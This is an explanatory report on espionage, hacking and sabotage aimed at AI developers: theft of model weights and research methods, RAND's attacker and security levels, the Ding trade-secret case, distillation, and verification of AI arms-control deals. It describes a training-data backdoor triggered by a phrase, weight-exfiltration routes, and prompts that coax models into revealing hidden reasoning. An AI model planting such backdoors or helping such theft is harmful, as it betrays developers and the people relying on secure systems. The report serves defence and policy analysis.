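# Espionage, hacking and sabotage in AI development and AI arms control

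## What spies and saboteurs want from AI and weapons programmes

Espionage, hacking and sabotage in AI development are attempts by states, criminals, commercial rivals or insiders to steal, alter or disrupt AI systems and the work that produces them. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers, over weeks or months of calculation on thousands of specialised chips, until it handles text, images or other data well. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Governments increasingly treat them as a matter of national security, which makes the companies that train them targets for foreign intelligence services.

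In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons they would otherwise build or use, usually with some way of checking that the other side complies. Espionage has always complicated such agreements, because inspectors and spies want to see many of the same things. If states ever try to limit AI by agreement, they will have the same problem. Intrusion threatens AI systems, and it also affects the chance that rivals could agree on limits and trust them.

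### What an AI programme holds

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the file of trained numbers needed to run it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about training, including the chips, data, methods and computation. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then use the model without restrictions, and the developer cannot monitor it for misuse. These figures are 2024 prices for 2024 models, but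 weights come first on most lists because making a model costs so much more than running a stolen copy. RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times per year. At that rate, a developer three years behind on methods would need more than twenty times the computation to match a rival. It could close that gap by stealing the methods, without buying more chips.

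Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved each one they built. To use a stolen method, however, the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers, much as a bomb design is of little use without fissile material. Weights have no real counterpart in a nuclear programme, because anyone who copies the file has the finished product.

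Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was small enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that good methods can make up for scarce hardware, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation and budget. But DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

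Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief has less reason to steal it. The valuable part is whatever a rival cannot get elsewhere, such as material that experts wrote to order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists records of what users typed among the industry's highly sensitive holdings. An intelligence service might want these records for what they reveal about the users, regardless of their value for training.

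Stolen chip designs would help a state that is building its own chip industry, but the state would still have to manufacture the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few firms can make the advanced parts. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A thief without access to those suppliers gains mostly knowledge, though some of it is useful for attacking chips, since a detailed design can show where a chip's security features are weak.

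Spies also want to know how far a programme has got, when its next model will be ready, how many chips it can use and where its bottlenecks are. This information gives a government time to speed up its own work or prepare a defence, and perhaps a list of targets, but it doesn't enable a thief to build or run anything. Weapons programmes guard the same kind of information, and the location and readiness of missiles can matter to an adversary as much as their blueprints.

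### Taking, altering and stopping

Security specialists aim to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. An intruder may want to undermine any of these, by stealing secrets, altering the system or stopping it from working. Both RAND reports concentrate on theft and mostly leave out alteration and disruption, so they cover only part of the threat.

The security company CrowdStrike reported that on 17 October 2026 a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA began using an AI-driven attack tool to target more than 200 organisations, including some in the US semiconductor and defence sectors. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine of the targets, where they installed a backdoor (a hidden way back in) and surveyed the networks. The choice of targets suggests espionage,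 but such access could equally be used for sabotage. The classic case of espionage in weapons programmes is that of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed details of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, closely followed that design.

An intruder might alter an AI system by slipping a few hundred doctored documents into its training data, so that the model writes sound code until a certain phrase appears in a request, then writes insecure code from that point on. This is also a backdoor, but inside the model. The best-known alteration in a weapons programme was made by Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010. It changed the instructions that controlled uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in order to damage them, making them run at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings.

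Stopping a system can be much cruder than stealing its secrets. An attacker who shuts down a data centre's cooling can halt a training run without learning anything about the model. Norwegian commandos did not need Germany's secrets to set back its nuclear programme in February 1943, when they blew up the heavy-water cells at the Vemork plant, which supplied German research.

Theft, hidden tampering and disruption differ in how soon the victim notices them. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never discover the theft. A hidden alteration works only until someone notices it. The owner of a data centre knows at once when it stops working, but may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack or a fault. This matters for arms control because states have to decide how to respond to a suspected intrusion or breach with the evidence they have at the time.

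### What an agreement on AI might limit

Baker and colleagues set out possible rules that would require developers to test frontier models for risks to international security, to disclose the models they train, to halt work on a model whose risks nobody can manage, or to restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might check limits on research itself. It also lists the risk that evaders could use a published study of verification as a guide.

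The most demanding proposal is a pause on frontier development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, either of which might cheat. In the model, cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As chips improve and multiply during the pause, a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research that both sides match extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to 31.8. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that cheaper monitoring can prolong an agreement.

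Most proposals, whatever they would limit, start by counting compute (the chips and the calculations done on them). Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals shared many measures, such as chip registries, tracking of chip production and on-site inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for focusing on compute. Frontier training needs huge amounts of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical objects that others can find, measure and, if necessary, withhold. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, so a monitoring system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. The alternatives look worse because, as Baker and colleagues point out, electricity has too many other uses for an inspector to account for it all, and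 data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

A compute threshold turns this into a rule by setting the number of arithmetical operations above which a training run falls under the agreement. The United States tried a domestic version in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, though it would take longer in practice because chips never run at full speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews such rules and finds none with an independent technical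 means of checking that the reported figures are accurate, or that developers have disclosed every run.

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. If methods keep improving at the historical rate, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today will need about an eighth as many in two years and will fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without another training run by letting it compute for longer before responding. A threshold therefore works best as a warning sign for large projects, and the parties would have to keep revising it.

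### Who checks, and with what

Writers on verification borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover must show that it complies, and the verifier checks. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a rival government or an international body. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many other states as a third party. Under a mutual agreement, each country is both prover and verifier, so it must weigh each inspection right it demands against granting its rival the same right.

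A state can monitor another without its help through national technical means, such as satellites, seismic stations and intercepted signals. The phrase entered treaty law in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty recognised these methods and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. They are only partly useful for monitoring AI. A satellite can find a large data centre, but Baker and colleagues observe that it is a big step from locating a data centre to knowing what its chips are doing.

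A dispute over on-site inspections helped to sink a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts how Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismic data could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit. Each visit was also an opportunity for espionage, an example of the transparency-security trade-off. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

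### An example: declared training runs

Daley also offers a hypothetical agreement specific enough to test ideas against. In it, the United States and China must declare to each other in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. They must also allow these runs to be monitored. Each side may train models as large as it likes if it meets these conditions.

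Each country's law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures did not match, it could ask for controlled access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the compute provider confirms the notification before it lets the run begin.

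Daley acknowledges that the example assumes both governments fear surprise more than they value secrecy, and that neither expects a small lead to turn into lasting dominance. A government in the lead that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival. The example also leaves out other countries, although some of them host chips on which either party could train in secret. It is still useful because it contains many targets for an intruder. Declarations reveal plans, the secretariat accumulates information that both sides' intelligence services would want, and a government that can falsify the records can hide a training run.

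No such agreement exists, and diplomacy has produced much less. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 recall that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026 they agreed on a further dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, though it is much easier to give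 notice of an accident than of one's next training run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, judges that even these modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

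## How model weights and research secrets are stolen, and how well they are guarded

To steal a frontier model, a thief must get into the developer's network or recruit an insider, then find the weights and copy out a file that may run to terabytes. Research secrets take up far less space. The difficulty of either theft depends largely on the attacker, so analysts of AI security rank attackers before recommending defences.

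### Five levels of attacker

RAND ranked hacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, in its 2024 study of model weights. Each level describes the people, time and money behind an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scale for algorithmic insights two years later.

| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Advantages at the start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
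| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, and hackers who try many targets at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals, and hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or an insider | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
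| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND's operational capacity (OC) levels classify individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, the highest level. A developer's risk of facing an OC5 operation therefore depends on how much a foreign government wants what the developer has.

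The budgets overstate the cost of state operations, because an agency that has found an unknown flaw in common software can use it against several targets at little extra cost. RAND also assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. A government willing to use force against a company on its own soil has easier ways to get the weights, and RAND's list of methods includes a military takeover.

### From first access to the weights

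RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and documented attacks. Attackers have used most of these methods in real intrusions. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

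An intrusion can begin outside a company's own systems. In the 2022 breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, the intruder first exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. The intruder captured the employee's master password, opened a company vault that held decryption keys, and used those keys to copy backups of customers' data from cloud storage. An intruder could steal model weights in much the same way.

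Five of RAND's categories mostly concern ways to gain access. Attackers can run unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws, including "zero-days", which the maker does not yet know about. They can compromise credentials, often by tricking an employee or finding an exposed password. Supply chain attacks go through the software, equipment and contractors that the target relies on. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Physical access ranges from planting a device (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer) to an armed break-in.

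The first account or machine an intruder controls usually does not have access to the weights. The intruder then has to collect more credentials or compromise the access control system itself, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the login software. It may be easier to bypass the main security system altogether, for example by stealing a second copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a poorly guarded server.

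The remaining two categories are more specialised. AI-specific attacks exploit flaws in machine-learning software or use prompts that make a system run code. They also include distillation and other ways of copying a model through its answers without breaking in. RAND's category of "nontrivial access to data or networks" includes wiretaps, ways to reach computers that have no outside connection, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions.

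RAND's experts scored how feasible each of 38 methods was for each level of attacker. They judged eight to be out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so most of the other 30 are open to criminals or insiders, though not necessarily to amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights, found several methods that even an OC1 attacker could use, such as exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, social engineering and compromised open-source software. These methods exploit the defender's carelessness. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

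These scores are expert judgements about a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states, and they disagreed most about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. RAND suspected its scores were too low, because several national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

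### Getting a terabyte out

A model's size helps the defender during exfiltration, because larger files take longer to transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit a second, and 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit a second.

On the fast line, a thief can copy the whole file overnight, with hours to spare. On the slow line, the thief copies about 1 per cent of the file each day and must go unnoticed for three months. A defender who discovers the leak after a month has lost about a third of the weights, which is not enough for a working model. Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the thief's time to 46 days, with some loss of quality.

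A limit on outgoing traffic also works against attacks that nobody recognises. Monitoring software has to distinguish theft from ordinary traffic, and a skilled intruder will disguise the theft, but a physically slow channel slows it even when it is disguised. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, as a last barrier that holds even if every other one fails. They add that the model must be much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

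Whether a developer can meet that condition depends on how it uses the model. At about four and a half bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 28,000 tokens every second, which is plenty for a research staff. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs 36 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief could take a terabyte in about two and a half days. This difference may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limiting output. Some called the limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

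Such limits do nothing to protect algorithmic insights. Ten pages of text come to perhaps 30,000 characters, which take a quarter of a second to send at 1 megabit a second. An employee who understands a method can also leave with it in their head, which no network device will detect.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 attack vectors against insights, in the same nine categories as the earlier list. Most come from that list, but six are new, mainly because people can pass insights on by communicating them. Spies can watch or listen from inside or outside the building, read a screen over somebody's shoulder, draw an employee out in conversation, or approach a former employee. They can also tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The participants in the study ranked human intelligence, meaning getting secrets through people, as the most serious threat, and many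 of their worries were about accidental leaks, such as a researcher saying too much at a conference. An internal AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also show one team's secrets to another.

### What each security level requires

RAND matched the five levels of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart operations at the matching attacker level, so an SL3 system should stop an OC3 operation. The standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system could plausibly claim to thwart most OC5 operations.

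SL1 is the level of security found in a competently run office. Staff log in with more than a password, and the company updates its software, keeps access logs, and relies on established cloud providers instead of building its own security.

At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and tracks every copy. It also pays outsiders to test its defences. These measures are meant to stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. They don't address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

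Insiders are a main concern at SL3. The developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights and has them work through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer also watches for unusual behaviour and sets decoys for intruders. It needs two independent layers of security because it has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access.

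SL4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. At critical points, the developer relies on specialised security devices rather than software or general-purpose hardware. One of these devices limits how fast data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing, which hides the weights from the rest of the machine while a chip is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors.

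At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where a product needs them. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come only from inside the company or from exceptionally reliable suppliers. The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight. Security comes before keeping the system running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

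Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for protecting insights. It adds to these measures and relies above all on dividing knowledge into compartments, so that no one person knows everything. At the second level, staff informally limit what they tell colleagues to what those colleagues need. The third level adds formal classification, codewords and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, staff report personal relationships and travel abroad under strict rules, and the company may plant false information to trace leaks. The fifth bans remote work, forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the top compartments, and may include living quarters on site. A company could protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

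### A draft standard for SL5

RAND outlined SL5 as a benchmark rather than a complete standard. A non-profit task force founded in March 2025, whose members include Thiergart and colleagues, is turning the outline into specifications. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, dated March 2026, focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

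The draft puts model development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. "Weight enclaves" within this network hold the most sensitive models and the systems that work on them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and has a hardware limit on what it can send out. To stay within that limit, a developer can strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

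Anything larger must leave on encrypted physical media. This is a problem for developers that spread a training run over several sites, because those sites constantly exchange updates to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could, for example, carry the updates between sites once a day, but concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and two people with security clearances must be present at all times. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so one compromised supplier cannot expose it alone.

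Some of what the draft requires is not yet on sale. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend partly on a separate processor, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI developers would have to press chip makers for them well in advance. The draft also requires developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, although it says the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

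### Known thefts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted "one, arguably two," referring to the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Neither leak involved a break-in by a foreign state. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, since a file can be copied without anyone noticing.

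The best-documented theft of AI research secrets was by one employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He had access to confidential details of the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges against him concerned this technical information, not model weights.

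The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files. By the trial, the total was more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports that 105 documents were central to the case. As plain text, 14,000 pages would take about six minutes to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection, so a bandwidth limit designed to protect weights would not have stopped the engineer.

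While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at the office. Asia Financial's *US Indicts Google Engineer of Stealing AI Secrets For China* (2024) reports that Google became suspicious only in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first upload. Google took his laptop on 4 January 2024, the day before he planned to resign.

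In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place.

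On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. At the sentencing he called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", but his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The second description is more worrying for other developers, because the theft went unnoticed for so long. Ding's lawyers argued that he never sold or used the information and that Google had failed to protect it properly.

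Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Five Chinese entities are on the list, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The court and the State Department could reach different results because they were deciding different questions. The espionage charges depended on what Ding knew and intended, and the ruling did not settle whether anyone in China gained from the files.

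### How well developers guard their models

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

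If the report is right, the two companies can probably stop most criminals and perhaps most insiders, but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. This assessment is imprecise, because RAND offered its levels as a rough guide and warned that deciding whether a real system meets one is difficult and even controversial. RAND also stresses that good protection against hacking does not make up for poor protection against bribery.

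*OpenAI تستنفر دفاعاتها السيبرانية خوفًا من تجسس الشركات الصينية* (2025), from the Arabic-language site البوابة التقنية, summarises a Financial Times article on some of OpenAI's security measures. OpenAI restricted sensitive projects to small groups of staff, moved much of its technology to computers without an internet connection, and put biometric locks on some rooms. To protect weights, it blocked all outgoing connections except those explicitly approved. A member of its security team linked the stricter approach to the release of a rival model by DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspected of copying its technology through distillation. OpenAI said the changes were preventive and did not follow any particular incident. Several of them correspond to measures at SL3 and above, but this does not show how well they work.

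Developers also publish commitments that tie stronger security to more capable models. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand without setting out concrete measures. Later versions went further, in ways that are hard to compare:

- Anthropic activated what it calls its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. The standard was meant mainly for non-state attackers and excluded states and sophisticated insiders.
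- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, used RAND's scale directly. It recommended higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set out security requirements in the company's own categories, without adopting RAND's levels.

Only Google DeepMind's version showed outsiders which attackers the company meant to stop at each stage, and even that was a recommendation. Anthropic, in its version, was the most open about which attackers it did not expect to stop. None of these documents promised protection against a top-priority state operation, so the reported rating does not contradict them.

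### Whether SL5 is attainable, and what it costs

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed much more about the upper levels than about SL1 and SL2. Their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

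The task force behind the draft standard is more optimistic, but its main use case is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from running its best models internally than from selling access to them. Such a company could cut its models off from the internet and keep most of their value. A company that depends on millions of customers could do this only if it kept its best model for itself and sold a lesser one. SL5 therefore seems more feasible for an internal research model than for a public product, and RAND said that protecting products at this level would take further research.

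Isolation slows research even where it is possible, because scientists like to try an idea, see what happens and change a line of code. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. Faster experiments can run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

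Security for insights is likely to be more burdensome than security for weights, because it restricts people and not just a file. A researcher at the highest level could not combine ideas from two of the top compartments, although new methods often come from combining ideas this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that advocates of strong security and critics of its expense agreed more than they seemed to. Both accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed over whether a given company's secrets were worth it. Most experts from intelligence thought shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

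Competition makes the decision harder. A developer that adopts these measures alone slows its own work while its rivals continue at full speed, and nobody can see the thefts it prevents. Waiting is also risky because shielded buildings and secure chips take years. The task force proposes preparing the slow parts now and leaving the decision for later. That seems sensible even for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5, although it would have to pay for buildings it might not use. Strong security would also hide more of a developer's work from foreign governments that monitor it, which could help or harm stability.

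### What a theft does to an agreement that counts compute

Suppose the United States and China adopted the hypothetical agreement that Daley describes, under which each declares its large training runs in advance. One of them then steals the other's newest model. The thief has nothing to declare, because its own chips have carried out no large training run. Its records are accurate, and an inspector who compared them with the chip inventory would find no discrepancy, even though the thief has acquired a capability that the declarations were supposed to reveal.

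A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, but at the prices RAND cited in 2024, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief may also want to train the model further, for example to adapt it to military work, and this training can be small enough to stay below the threshold.

Stolen methods also weaken the agreement by reducing the computation a country needs to train a model. At the historical rate of progress, a country that acquires methods one year ahead of its own can do with about 3.6 × 10^25 operations what would otherwise take 10^26. If the threshold for declaring a training run is 10^26 operations, the country no longer has to declare that run.

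The victim of a theft sees its rival field an equally good model without having declared a training run that could have produced it. The victim may not know whether the rival stole the model, trained it in secret, or found a more efficient method by itself. Compute records may help expose a secret run, but they look the same after a theft as after an honest discovery. The victim might accuse its rival of a breach that never took place. Comparing the two models' weights could reveal a direct copy, but each government would have to let the other examine the file it most wants to protect.

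## Copying a model by querying it

A rival who cannot reach a model's weights can still train another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. This requires only the access a customer has, so the isolated networks, vetted staff and traffic limits that protect weights do little to prevent it.

### From prompts to a second model

Google researchers introduced "knowledge distillation" in 2015. In its technical form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities a "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model do not show customers all of those probabilities. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, outsiders instead collect the text the teacher writes and train the student to predict it.

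The copier first writes prompts that cover a skill it wants, such as repairing software. A program sends them to the target model through its API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model, and stores the answers. The copier discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a collection usually contains around a million prompts. Reinforcement learning normally follows, in which the copier's model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

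A model's answers are much more useful to a copier when they include its reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without this reasoning. Many American developers therefore hide it, and copiers try to trick the model into revealing it. Copiers can also show the model a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that might have led to it.

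A stronger target model can also clean errors out of the copier's existing data, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The target can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning too. This grading matters most for work that is hard to check, such as translating a whole codebase into another programming language.

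### What the copy lacks

Distillation works best when the student is weak in a field and the teacher is strong. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A first batch of answers from a frontier model would give a rival a starting point, but the rival would still have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. For most of this work, the student must use its own attempts rather than another model's.

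The results are also unpredictable. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, and the best teacher is frequently, and unexpectedly, a smaller model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards against misuse.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities the thief has never thought to ask about, while distillation copies only what the prompts draw out and the student model learns. Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot steal a model wholesale.

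### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
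| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps |

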